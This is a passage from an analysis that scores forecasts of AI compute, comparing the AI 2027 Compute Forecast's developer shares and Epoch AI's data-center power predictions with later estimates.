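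A later interview with Patel has a section headed "Two labs will soon control most of the world's compute". Epoch AI estimated in May that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows a third faster than the world's each year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, their share would pass half in early 2029 if it started at 20 percent, or in early 2030 if it started at 15 percent. At that pace, the claim holds only if "soon" includes the end of the decade. "Control" could mean owning chips, renting them or buying most of the new ones.

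### The shares in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A supplement to it, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects each developer's share of the world's AI compute by December 2027. For illustration, it assumes that OpenAI would be the leader. The table compares Dean's shares with Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The "steady path" column assumes that each share grows at a constant rate between Dean's two dates. The last two columns divide the same fleets by the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and by the roughly 16 million that were probably running.

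| Developer | Dean: end of 2024 | Dean: December 2027 | Steady path: end of 2025 | Estimated share of chips sold | Estimated share of chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 16% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 6% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 12% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

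As a share of chips sold, all five developers were within a percentage point of the forecast path. That is impressive for a forecast made in the spring of 2025, but the evidence can't confirm such precision, because Anthropic's interval alone runs from about 4 to 9 percent. Dean also started Anthropic too high, giving it 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's estimate from spending is 209,000.

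Dean also projected absolute amounts for the leading company. He expected it to use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025, and OpenAI probably averaged 0.9 to 1.0 million. For 2026 he expected 4 million, with spending of $30 billion in one of his tables and $40 billion in another. Those figures imply a price of $0.86 to $1.14 per H100e-hour, because he thought compute would keep getting cheaper, but rents rose. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion it planned at $1.60 to $2.00 per H100e-hour, it will average 2.9 to 3.6 million H100e. Dean's forecast would then be too low in dollars and too high in chips.

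Two of the 2027 shares already look unlikely. Dean assumed that xAI would keep using all its own chips, but SpaceX now rents most of them to rivals. SpaceXAI should have about 0.8 million H100e for its own use in early 2027, or 2 percent of the 40 million that Dean expected the world to have by then. On a steady path to 12 percent, its share would be 6.6 percent at that point. Counting chips by owner would give SpaceX about 5 percent. Dean also assumed that Google would devote 90 percent of its compute to developing advanced AI, but Google expects its cloud business to take just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026. To reach 90 percent, DeepMind would need all the rest plus about 80 percent of the cloud half. Epoch AI's central estimate of DeepMind's share of the cloud half is 35 percent.

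The word "leader" is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean the company that owns the most compute or the one that uses the most. The AI Futures Project expected the leading American company to have 15 to 20 percent of the world's advanced compute in 2026 and 2027. Google already owned about a quarter at the end of 2025, but no developer's share by use had a central estimate above 11 percent. The Metaculus question *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) has the same ambiguity, because its title refers to capacity "held by a single organisation" on January 1, 2028. The 85 forecasters' combined estimate was 25.4 percent, which is close to Google's share at the end of 2025 if "held" means owned, but more than double the top user's share if it means used.

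### Forecasts about single sites

Forecasts about particular data centers are the easiest to check, because satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* listed five sites and the month when each would probably reach 1 gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling. The month listed for SpaceX's Colossus 2 was February 2026.

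Colossus 2 was late in reaching 1 gigawatt. It had about 556,000 H100e by April. If those were GB200s, they needed about 0.46 gigawatts of IT power, and the whole building needed 0.5 to 0.8 gigawatts. By mid-2026 it had about 1.1 million H100e, which needed 0.9 gigawatts of IT power and at least 1.0 gigawatts for the building. So it had probably reached 1 gigawatt of facility power by then, but not of IT power.

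Epoch AI's forecast that Amazon's Indiana campus would reach 1 gigawatt in January is harder to score. The campus had 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which needed about 610 megawatts of IT power. Its total draw was therefore somewhere between 0.7 and 1.0 gigawatts, depending on cooling and other overhead. To settle the forecast, Amazon or the local utility would have to publish a power reading for the whole campus.
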